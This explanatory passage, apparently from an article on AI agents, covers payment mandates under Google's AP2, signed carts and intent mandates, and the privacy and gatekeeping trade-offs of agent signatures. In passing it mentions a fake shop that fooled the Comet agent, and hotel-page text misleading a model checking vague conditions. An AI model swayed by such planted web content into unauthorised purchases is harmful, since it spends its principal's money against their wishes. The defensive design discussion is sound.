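A payment mandate comes closer to showing what the principal has allowed. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), published in September 2025, has separate kinds of mandate depending on whether the principal is present to approve a purchase. Visa and Mastercard have also introduced schemes for payments by agents.

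Take the hotel room from the section on disclosures, which costs €115 a night plus a €25 resort fee. With the principal present, a one-night booking would go roughly like this:

1. The hotel's server writes a cart that lists the room, the payee, the total of €140 and an expiry time. The hotel signs the cart, which commits it to the price.
2. The agent passes the cart to the principal's phone, which displays it on a screen that the agent can't alter.
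3. The principal approves it, for example with a fingerprint. The phone calculates a hash of the cart and signs it with a key that the agent can't access.
4. The companies that handle the payment check the signatures and the hash before any money moves.

If $c$ is the cart and $p$ the principal's private key, the approval is

$$\sigma = \text{Sign}_p(H(c))$$

If the hotel or a misled agent later changes €140 to €165, the cart's hash changes and the approval no longer matches it. The fee also appears on the principal's screen even if the agent doesn't mention it. But the principal can still approve the cart without reading it, as people often do with other prompts.

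The other kind, an intent mandate, lets an agent buy something while its principal is away, for example when concert tickets go on sale at 3 a.m. The principal signs the conditions in advance. In the first version of AP2, these include a plain-language description of the purchase and an expiry time. The principal can also name permitted sellers and products, require that the purchase be refundable, or require their own approval of the final cart.

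Precise conditions protect the principal better than vague ones because software can check them exactly. If a mandate had named Walmart as the only permitted seller, the fake Walmart shop that fooled Comet couldn't have signed a cart as Walmart, and the payment would have failed. But if a mandate describes "a quiet room near the station", a model has to decide whether a room qualifies, and text on the hotel's page could mislead it. The payment company also has to record each purchase, because otherwise an agent could use a mandate for one room to book ten.

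### Who could lose out

Signing reduces some people's privacy more than others'. A signature from Roamer reveals only that one of its 10,000 customers is visiting. If someone runs their own agent and signs with a key on their own domain, every site they visit can recognise them. They could change the domain regularly, but would lose any reputation the old one had earned. Meunier and Major acknowledge that signing reduces anonymity. They advise people who don't want their agents identified to use something else, but that works only while sites continue to accept unsigned visitors.

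Another objection is that large network companies could decide which agents get to use the web. Many sites leave the checking to Cloudflare, so its default settings and its list of verified bots can affect an agent's access to all of them. In August 2025, Cloudflare accused Perplexity of disguising its crawlers and removed it from the list. Perplexity disputed this, saying Cloudflare had mistaken another company's traffic for Perplexity's. Defenders of Web Bot Auth can reply that the protocol is open, that any site can check signatures itself, and that operators don't have to register with anyone. Even so, a site can refuse an agent it doesn't recognise.

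Small operators gain something from signatures, because publishing a key costs little while a dedicated block of internet addresses is expensive. Open-source agents have a harder problem, because anyone can read a private key included in public code. Someone who runs Browser Use at home therefore can't sign as Browser Use. They need their own key, which no site will recognise at first, or a company that signs for them and may learn which sites they visit. Commercial browsers that run on customers' computers have much the same problem, since an attacker could extract a key that came with the software.

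Stolen and borrowed credentials can be misused in all of these schemes, but the possible damage varies. A thief with an operator's key can pose as its agent on every site that trusts the key. A rented personhood credential gives an attacker one more person's quota. A stolen mandate for one €140 hotel room should be worth very little, because it names the payee and the amount, and the payment company should accept it only once.
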